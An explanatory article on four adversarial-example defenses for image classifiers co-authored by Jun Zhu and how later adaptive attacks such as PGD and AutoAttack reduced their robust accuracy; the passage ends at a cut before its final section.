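# Four defenses against adversarial examples co-authored by Jun Zhu, and how they fared under later attacks

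## Adversarial examples and how a defense is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck." An ordinary classifier may label nine out of ten new pictures correctly and still get nearly all of them wrong once an attacker has adjusted the pixels, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but most did not last. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most defenses had been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

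Jun Zhu holds a Bosch AI professorship in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to his *Short Biography*. His Tsinghua homepage lists adversarial robustness, Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning among his interests. Between 2018 and 2020 he co-authored several defenses against adversarial examples, including the four listed below. Tsinghua's *Publications* page lists the first three papers, and the fourth came out at the end of 2020.

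- *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first author Fangzhou Liao, CVPR 2018. A second network cleans the image before the classifier processes it.
- *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, first author Tianyu Pang, ICML 2019. Several networks classify the image together, and training pushes them to disagree about the wrong classes.
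- *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, first author Tianyu Pang, ICLR 2020. A new training loss pulls the features of each class toward a fixed point.
- *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, first author Yinpeng Dong, NeurIPS 2020. The network trains against a whole distribution of perturbations for each image instead of a single one.

CVPR is a leading computer vision conference, and the other three are the main machine learning conferences. Later attacks nevertheless reduced the accuracy of the first three defenses, when used alone, to about zero.

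### The perturbation budget

Given a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a second image x′ that is close to x but for which f(x′) ≠ y. Researchers usually measure closeness by ‖x′ − x‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. They count x′ as close if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is called the perturbation budget.

Image files store color values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images in ten classes, the usual budget for an attack is 8/255, or about 0.031. This means the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 on the original scale.

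Robust accuracy, the main measure of a defense, is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack within the budget. It depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. Anyone can verify a misclassified image that an attack finds within the budget, but an attack may fail only because it was done badly. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack might lower.

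A limit on pixel changes only roughly represents what real attackers can do, since they could also rotate the image. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. They also argue that worst-case testing matters when nobody is attacking, because random tests can miss rare failures. A system that fails once in a billion tries has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests.

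### Attacks that climb the loss

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, normally the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

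The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The method changes every pixel value by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. No attack within the budget could do better if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, because each pixel would independently add as much to the loss as the budget allows. But a deep network's loss is not linear, and a change that raises it near x may lower it a little further away. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method in 2014 to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, and Carlini and colleagues warn that it "was never intended to be a strong attack."

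Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_i), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. With ε = 0.031, a value that began at 0.500 may end anywhere from 0.469 to 0.531, so if a step carries it to 0.535, Proj returns it to 0.531. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so the direction can change as the image changes. The usual version starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker runs it several times per image because different starting points lead to different final images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that these repeats can raise the success rate by 10% or more. With too few steps or a poorly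 chosen α, the attack will miss adversarial examples that exist.

Once there is a decent attack, the obvious defense is to train on what it produces. This is adversarial training, which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues put in its standard form in 2017:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights and 𝔼 for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on an image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the average of these losses. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it, with a fresh run against the current weights at every training step. These runs make training several times slower, and the network usually loses some accuracy on ordinary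 images.

Adversarial training provides partial robustness that holds up under later attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported 47.04% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255, where an undefended network scores about zero. Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the same model with newer methods in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and it still scored 44.04%, a small loss by the standards of this field. The attack used in training has to be strong, however, because a network trained against a weak one can learn to make that attack fail without becoming robust to others.

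### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights but may be able to send images to the model and see its outputs. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute network and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Either kind of attack can be oblivious, meaning it ignores the defense, or adaptive, meaning it is designed to defeat that defense.

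A defense might smooth an image by averaging neighboring pixels, round each value to one of a few coarse levels, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. An oblivious attacker runs PGD on the bare classifier and submits the resulting images to the defended system. Smoothing averages out much of the pixel-by-pixel change, so the defense looks good. A white-box attacker then runs off-the-shelf PGD on the full system. Because of the rounding, a tiny change to the input almost always leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD has no direction to move in and the defense looks even better.

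An adaptive attacker notices the rounding and keeps it when computing the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Tramèr and colleagues say this trick, called backward pass differentiable approximation, is often effective against cleaning steps that have no usable gradient. It gives the attacker a usable gradient, and the accuracy of the model that did so well in the first two tests collapses. A black-box attacker might also succeed sometimes by transferring adversarial examples from a similar network without the rounding. But Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so surviving one is weak evidence that a defense works.

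Only the adaptive test is good evidence of security. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and rely only on a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a key. They call resistance to an oblivious attacker "an absolute bare-minimum."

Mixup inference, which Pang, Kun Xu and Zhu presented at ICLR 2020, blends each incoming image with randomly chosen images and averages the logits over the blends. The strongest network they used it on had gone through a form of adversarial training and, without the blending, had a robust accuracy of 42.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With the blending, accuracy was 63.4% against an oblivious attack and roughly 57% against the paper's own adaptive attack, which averaged the finished perturbations from several PGD runs, each ineffective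 by itself. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. They concluded that the defense added about one point, and thought that more repeats would probably remove some of that too.

### Gradient masking

The rounding step in the imagined defense is an example of gradient masking. The defense hides the useful gradients, so weak attacks fail, but the adversarial examples still exist. Designers seldom intend this. Randomness, very large logits or a jagged loss can also cause it.

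The k-Winners-Take-All defense of Xiao and colleagues (2020) masks gradients deliberately. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image cause abrupt changes inside the network. Xiao and colleagues reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, and accuracy dropped to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, so the masking had made the network less robust.

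Masking usually leaves traces in a defense's test results if someone runs the right checks. PGD should beat the one-step method. An attack that uses the gradients should beat one that only sends queries, and the query attack should succeed on very few images where the gradient attack fails. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the shorter attack had not finished. An adaptive attack that does little better than an oblivious one is also suspicious, which is partly why mixup inference drew attention.

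Accuracy should also fall to random guessing as the budget grows. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10% with ten balanced classes. A 2019 defense by Verma and Swami, built on error-correcting codes, scored nearly 40% at that budget. Verma and Swami presented the accuracy curve as evidence that the defense did not rely on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues took it as a sign of gradient masking and found a numerically unstable chain of functions in the code. After they removed it and made a few other refinements to the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 was under 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

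### Two evaluations from 2020

By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included some adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether those attacks were effective. They picked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences to cover a range of ideas. Three came from Zhu's group: mixup inference, the diverse ensemble and the new training loss. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks weakened all thirteen defenses, and reduced the accuracy of the diverse ensemble and the new training loss to about zero.

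For each defense, they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about why the original attack might have fallen short, and tested those guesses. They began with something close to plain gradient descent and added complexity only where a simpler attack had failed. Much of the effort went into finding a "consistent" loss function, one where a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. Several of the original attacks had maximized quantities that could rise without bringing the image closer to a wrong label. Sometimes it was easier to target each wrong class in turn and keep whichever attempt worked. Sometimes they pushed the image's internal features toward those of an image from another class. None of this required new techniques, and they concluded that the problem with published evaluations was methodological.

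They also contacted every defense's authors before submitting the paper. For all but one defense, the authors acknowledged that the attacks worked, and for the other, no one replied. This makes it hard to argue that the attackers had misconfigured a model.

Work of this kind takes experts a long time. To give people a test they could run without tuning, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a new loss. Both start with a step of 2ε and halve it when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result so far has stopped improving. After each halving, they resume from the best point. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to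 5,000 random changes per image. AutoAttack counts the defense as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Two attacks may succeed on the same share of images but on different ones, so accuracy under all four is often lower than under the strongest single attack.

The new loss deals with a specific kind of gradient masking. Write z_i for the logit of class i and p_i for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

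$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

When the network is nearly certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms become tiny. Now multiply every logit by 100. The classifier makes exactly the same decisions as before, but the terms become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio:

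$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third-highest, so the denominator is the gap between them. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 4 and 2, and the correct class has the logit of 10. The loss is (4 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.75. With logits of 1,000, 400 and 200, the loss is −600/800, which is also −0.75 because the factor of 100 cancels. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss becomes positive only when another class has a higher logit than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

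The choice of loss can greatly change an attack's result. On a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, the model classified 81.30% of the test images correctly with no attack, 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of the attack, and 41.16% under the version with the new loss. For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

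Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automated tool could be more than that. Both teams tested four of the same defenses. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the hand-built attacks by Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense completely. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All only to 18.5%. It also doesn't apply directly to defenses that try to detect and reject adversarial images.

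## Cleaning the image before it is classified: the guided denoiser

One defense against adversarial examples is to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. Neural networks that remove noise from photographs already existed, and a defender can put one in front of a trained classifier without retraining the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The obvious version hardly worked. Their improved version, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), won a competition against more than a hundred other defenses. In 2018, two other teams ran a standard attack on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero.

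### Why restoring the pixels was not enough

The denoiser is a U-net, a network that shrinks an image in stages, then enlarges it, with side connections that carry fine detail across. It estimates the perturbation, and the system subtracts that estimate from the image. Liao and colleagues first trained it to make the denoised image match the clean original pixel by pixel. They put it in front of Inception v3, a standard classifier that labels 76.7% of the clean test images correctly.

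Pixel error was a poor guide to whether the classifier would get an image right. The denoiser was trained to reduce pixel error, and at ε = 16/255 it removed about 60% of the average error. Yet accuracy was 13.8%, slightly worse than the 14.4% with no defense. At ε = 4/255 it removed about a fifth of the error, and accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. A cruder network, which squeezed the whole image through a narrow middle layer and lost much of the detail, left twice as much pixel error at ε = 4/255 as the attack had caused, but it scored 51.4%. Its accuracy on clean images dropped to 58.3%.

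To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared each layer's output for a denoised image with its output for the clean original. On thirty adversarial images, the average difference started small and grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was close to the difference that an untreated adversarial image causes, and much larger than the one that random noise causes. They called this the error amplification effect. If each of ten layers increased the relative error by half, for example, an error of 1% would grow to 58%. The attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the classifier, and whatever the denoiser leaves behind can still have some of that effect, but a pixel loss treats it like any other small error.

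### Training on the classifier's output

HGD keeps the U-net and changes the loss. If D(x′) is the perturbation that the denoiser estimates for an adversarial image x′, and z(x) is the list of logits that the classifier gives for an image x, then

$$\hat{x} = x' - D(x'), \qquad L = \lVert z(\hat{x}) - z(x) \rVert_1$$

The loss is the L1 distance between the two lists, the sum of the absolute differences. If the logits are 10, 4 and 2 for the clean image and 7, 6 and 2 for the denoised one, the loss is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. The training program computes the gradient of this loss back through the classifier and into the denoiser, but changes only the denoiser's weights. Training requires no labels, since the clean image supplies the target. Liao and colleagues also tried a version that compares features in the last convolutional layer and one that uses the true labels. All three versions performed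 about equally well, and the team made the logit version the default.

For training, they took 30 images from each of the 1,000 classes and attacked each image in seven ways, producing 210,000 adversarial images. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and versions of it with two, four or eight steps, aimed at Inception v3 and two other networks. The perturbation budgets ranged from 1/255 to 16/255.

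The main rival was ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and others introduced in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). It trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against other, fixed networks. The table gives each defense's accuracy, in percent, on the same test images. One set of adversarial images comes from attacks on the undefended Inception v3, alone or together with the two other networks. The other set comes from attacks on Inception v4, which was not used to train HGD.

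| Defense | No attack | Attack on Inception v3, ε = 4/255 | Attack on Inception v3, ε = 16/255 | Attack on Inception v4, ε = 4/255 | Attack on Inception v4, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| HGD (logits) | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

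HGD did better than ensemble adversarial training on every set of adversarial images and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Training HGD took at most 30 passes over 210,000 images, while ensemble adversarial training took about 200 passes over 1.2 million. HGD therefore processed roughly one fortieth as many images, counting repeats, partly because it starts with an already trained classifier.

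The denoiser also worked with a classifier and classes it had not been trained on. When Liao and colleagues put a denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, accuracy at ε = 16/255 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. A denoiser trained with the ResNet itself reached 72.9%. In another experiment, they trained on 750 of the classes and tested on the other 250. Accuracy was 73.9% at ε = 4/255 and 65.7% at ε = 16/255, compared with about 15% without the defense.

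Although HGD is meant to remove noise, its denoised images were further from the clean originals, in pixels, than the adversarial images had been. Its changes correlated strongly with the attacker's perturbation, but they were too large and added a lot of other noise. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD partly cancels the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own, and suggested thinking of it as an "anti-adversarial transformer." This should have been a warning, because the classifier is as sensitive to small changes as before and HGD relies on that sensitivity. An attacker who can choose the denoiser's input may be able to steer its output too.

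### First place among 107 teams

In 2017 Google Brain organized a contest at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called, in which teams submitted attacks, defenses or both. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow et al., 2018) describes the rules and results, and its co-authors include Zhu, Liao and other members of the winning team. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, with a budget between 4/255 and 16/255, and ran every defense on the resulting images. The attackers had to fool classifiers they did not know and could not query. There were 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label, 65 that aimed for a specific one, and 107 defenses.

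The Tsinghua team entered the version of HGD that compares features. They trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, two of which had gone through ensemble adversarial training, and averaged the four sets of logits. The entry came first with a score of 0.9532, against 0.9235 for the runner-up, and ran in less than half the time.

The score is essentially the share of images classified correctly, averaged over all the attacks. It is higher than the 72% or so in the earlier tests, but the organizers labeled the images with an existing classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which probably favored easy images. The average also included the attacks that aimed for a specific label, which Kurakin and colleagues found much weaker than the others. The winning entry classified only 11.8% of the images correctly against the attack that reduced its accuracy most. The best defense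 by this measure finished 24th overall. It randomly perturbed each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network, and its accuracy was at least 53.6% against every submitted attack.

The win still shows that HGD was very good, on average, at stopping attacks from people who had no access to it and had not designed their attacks around it. The competition was a better test than one the defenders set for themselves, because the attacks came from independent teams with a strong incentive to succeed. But the 11.8% shows that HGD was far from reliable even under the competition's rules.

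### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

Liao and colleagues described HGD as robust to white-box attacks too. But they made their "white-box" images by attacking Inception v3 without the denoiser, and nobody had yet computed a gradient through the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that these "should be called oblivious attacks." They had also used the same kinds of attack to train the denoiser.

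Doing so is easy. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no randomness, so the denoiser and the classifier together make one longer network. An adaptive attacker simply climbs the loss of that longer network:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x' - D(x')),\, y\big)$$

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, did this with PGD at ε = 2/255, half the smallest budget in the original tests. In their replication, HGD scored 75% against the oblivious attack and 0% against the adaptive one. They pointed out that Gu and Rigazio had seen something similar in 2014 on images of handwritten digits, where a denoising network protected the classifier from an oblivious attacker but made the combined system more vulnerable to a white-box one.

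Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, got the same result with the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released. They ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together at ε = 4/255, which reduced accuracy to 0%. They also tried to make the classifier assign each image a randomly chosen wrong label, and succeeded every time. HGD's gradients were usable, so the attack didn't need the kind of workaround for masked gradients that many broken defenses require. The original evaluation had missed the weakness because it attacked the wrong network.

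Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are less likely to happen to practical systems than black-box attacks, so defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable. Uesato and colleagues partly agreed, and listed HGD among the methods that had made progress against black-box attackers. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a system might have a defense and try to get around it. Even a black-box attacker may know which defense a system uses and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

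Athalye and Carlini have the stronger argument, at least for HGD. An attacker who knows that a system uses HGD could train a similar denoiser on 30,000 images, run PGD through that copy, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the real system. Later, even general-purpose attacks worked well. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a transfer attack that succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defenses, including HGD. For the average to be that high, the attack must have succeeded against HGD on more than 40% of images, even if it always succeeded against the other five.

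Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) still repeat the original claims in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*. They describe HGD as improving robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks and give its best performance as 72.2%, the transfer result at ε = 16/255. Their entry on HGD mentions neither of the 2018 evaluations that reduced its accuracy to zero. Their table also lists PGD among the attacks it covers, a mistake that may have arisen because Liao and colleagues abbreviated their pixel-guided denoiser as PGD.

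### Cleaning with diffusion models

Newer cleaning methods use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise step by step, and these have only partly withstood adaptive attacks. The best-known, DiffPure (2022), adds random noise to the image and then removes it, ideally along with the perturbation. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but it used approximate gradients because storing all the cleaning steps takes too much memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) recomputed the steps to get exact gradients, and accuracy fell to about 42%. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, it was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured 39.45% on CIFAR-10 when the system cleaned each image ten times and took a majority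 vote, but 17.19% when a single wrong answer among the ten counted as a failure. Another attack in the same paper, which makes smooth changes and limits their visibility instead of their size at each pixel, left at most about 3% even with voting. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports better results for a cleaner that repeatedly adjusts the image to make it more natural according to a diffusion model, though so far the evidence comes from the paper's own tests. Under the usual limit on pixel changes, DiffPure with voting does about as well on CIFAR-10 as Mądry's adversarially trained model from 2017, but it has to run a diffusion model many times for every image.

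## Diverse ensembles and compact features: two changes to the training loss

The next two defenses change the training loss and leave the image unmodified. Both were meant to provide robustness without the heavy computation of adversarial training. Adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP) trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. The max-Mahalanobis center loss (MMC loss) trains one network to cluster the features of each class around a fixed point. Both added little computation and barely reduced accuracy on clean images, but neither provided robustness by itself.

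### Making the members of an ensemble disagree

An ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks, called its members. This usually improves accuracy, because the members make different mistakes. It helps less against an attacker, because networks trained on the same images tend to share weaknesses, so an adversarial example for one often transfers to the others. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to make transfer harder by training the members together, with an extra loss term that pushes their predictions apart.

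Earlier definitions of diversity had included the members' predictions for the correct class. That suited ensembles of weak classifiers, but modern networks are usually right, and making some of them less sure of the right answer would cost accuracy. Pang and colleagues therefore left out the correct class. For each member, they took the list of probabilities, deleted the entry for the correct class, and rescaled the rest to a vector of length 1. If M is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, the ensemble diversity is

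$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

This is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. It equals 1 if no two members give any probability to the same wrong class, and 0 if two members divide probability among the wrong classes in exactly the same proportions.

Suppose three members classify a picture of a dog into one of ten classes. Each member gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and gives 0.1 to each of three wrong classes: car, frog and ship for the first member, plane, truck and cat for the second, and bird, deer and horse for the third. Each rescaled vector has three entries of 0.577 and six zeros. The vectors are perpendicular, so the diversity is 1. If the second member instead gave 0.1 to each of car, frog and cat, it would share two classes with the first, and the diversity would be 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56. The method's name is unrelated to adaptive attacks; it is called "adaptive"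 because the members can divide up the wrong classes differently for each image.

The full training loss for an image is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED}$$

Here K is the number of members, F^k_y is the probability member k assigns to the correct class, and F̄ is the average prediction. H is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. The coefficients α and β set the strength of the two added terms.

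Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term does nothing without the entropy term. If α = 0, the best solution is for every member to give the correct class a probability of 1, just as in ordinary training. This is because, after rescaling, three wrong classes with probabilities of 0.1 produce the same vector as three with 0.0001, so the diversity term has no effect on the wrong classes' total probability. The cross-entropy falls as that total shrinks, so training reduces it to zero.

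With the entropy term, the best probability F_y for the correct class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{F_y} = \frac{\alpha}{K}\,\log\frac{F_y\,(C-1)}{1-F_y}$$

where C is the number of classes. For three members and ten classes, a probability of 0.7 requires α ≈ 1.41, and the value in the experiments, α = 2, gives about 0.59. The entropy term applies only to the average prediction, in which all nine wrong classes should get equal shares. It leaves open how the members divide those classes among themselves, and the diversity term then favors a division with no overlap, as in the dog example.

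Ideally, if an attacker made the first member predict "car", the other two would still give that class almost no probability. But training computes both terms on clean images, so they control what the members predict at the original image without limiting how fast those predictions change as the pixels change. A member that gives "car" almost no probability at the original image may give it nearly all the probability after a tiny change to the pixels.

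### An attack that stopped too early

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small ResNet-20 networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ADP ensemble's error rate was 6.56%, slightly lower than the 6.78% of an ordinary ensemble, and training took only around 10% longer. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble. With the entropy term alone, accuracy was 43.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the diversity term.

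Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that ADP would do better than adversarial training, as it seemed to at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. Those two numbers come from different attacks. Under PGD, ADP did worse, with 30.4% against 32.8%. But under the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, it did better, with 31.0% against 27.8%. It also did better under the one-step attack and under a version of BIM with momentum, so there was still reason to be suspicious.

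They also noticed that BIM sometimes did more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. The attack settings may explain this. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of size ε/10, so a pixel value could move by at most ε. That is just enough for BIM, which starts at the original value, to reach the edge of the budget. PGD starts at a random point, and a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other, which is almost 2ε away.

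Tramèr and colleagues took the released model with a reported accuracy of 48.4% and improved the attack one change at a time, keeping ε at 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three runs per image | 7 |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5 |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0 |

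Using more than 250 steps made no difference. The Brendel & Bethge attack works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from an image that the ensemble already gets wrong, well outside the perturbation budget, and moves along the border between right and wrong answers toward the original image.

Nothing in this sequence was designed specifically for ADP, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason for the ADP loss to cause gradient masking. The larger steps alone accounted for almost half of the drop. Three of the seven attacks in the original paper were closely related and used the same ten small steps, so they could all fail for the same reason.

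Croce and Hein reached the same conclusion with AutoAttack, measuring 0.00% accuracy for ADP at ε = 0.02. They also tested an ensemble that combined ADP with adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from a reported 34.0% to 1.02%, far below the 44% that Mądry's adversarially trained network keeps at a larger budget. Pang and colleagues had used a milder form of adversarial training, in which half of each batch was clean and the budget varied between 0.01 and 0.05, and their training attack may also have been too weak. Croce and Hein did not test the same ensemble without ADP, so it is unclear whether ADP reduced its robustness.

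### Does less transfer make an ensemble robust?

ADP may have failed because it didn't reduce transfer enough, or because reducing transfer is not sufficient. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence for both. They trained an ADP ensemble of three networks and attacked one member at a time at ε = 0.03. Between 60% and 70% of the successful attacks also fooled another member. So the members gave different probabilities to the wrong classes on clean images but still shared most of their weaknesses.

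Their own method, DVERGE, targets those weaknesses directly. For example, it takes a picture of a cat and changes it slightly until one member's internal features resemble those for a truck. The picture still looks like a cat, and DVERGE trains the other members to label it "cat." Repeating this for every member teaches each one to resist the changes that fool the others. After this training, only 3–6% of attacks that fooled one member also fooled another.

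Even so, Yang and colleagues describe DVERGE's robustness to white-box attacks as quite low. This makes sense because a white-box attacker can use the gradient of the average prediction to look for one perturbation that fools enough members at once, instead of attacking one member and relying on transfer to the others. This is harder than fooling a single member, but it is still possible when transfer is low. Yang and colleagues recommend adding adversarial training to defend against white-box attacks. The combination was more accurate than adversarial training alone on clean images and under transfer attacks, but less robust to white-box attacks with larger budgets.

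### Pulling features toward fixed centers

The MMC loss changes how a single network arranges its features, the d numbers that the layer before the logits computes for each image. These numbers can be treated as a point z in d-dimensional space. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, started from a theoretical result by Ludwig Schmidt and others that a robust classifier may need far more training images than one that is only accurate. They could not add images to CIFAR-10, so they tried to pack the features of the existing images more tightly, so that each image would have more neighbors from its own class.

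Ordinary training doesn't do this. The softmax cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, and a feature point can often lower it by moving further and further out. Pang and colleagues replaced it with a squared distance:

$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

The point μ_y is the center for class y. The centers are all the same distance from the origin, 10 in the main experiments, and spread so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Three centers form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The centers stay fixed during training. If they could move, training might reduce the loss to zero by sending every feature and center to the same point. To classify a new image, the network picks the class with the nearest center.

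The theoretical argument concerns the density of training points in feature space. All points with the same loss ℓ lie on a sphere of radius √(2ℓ) around their center. Pang and colleagues divided the number of training points in a thin shell by the shell's volume, and got

$$\mathrm{density}(z) \;\propto\; \frac{N_k\, p_k(\ell)}{\ell^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where N_k is the number of training images in class k and p_k(ℓ) describes how their losses are distributed. (Allowing for how the shell's thickness depends on ℓ gives an exponent of (d − 2)/2, which makes no difference to the argument.) As training lowers the loss, the points crowd into a much smaller volume and the density rises steeply. With softmax, the corresponding count covers only those images of class k that have the same runner-up class. On ImageNet, that averages fewer than two images for each pair of classes, compared with about 1,300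 images per class for the MMC loss.

But this argument is again about clean images. However tight the clusters are, a small change to the pixels may still move an image's features from one center to another, because the MMC loss does not limit how far the features move. Pang and colleagues offered the link between density and robustness as an intuition and did not prove it.

Their measurements seemed to support it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an MMC network kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 3.6% for an ordinarily trained network. Its clean accuracy was almost the same (92.7% against 92.9%). With randomly placed centers it kept 18.4% under the attack, so the placement seemed to help too.

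### Targeting each center in turn

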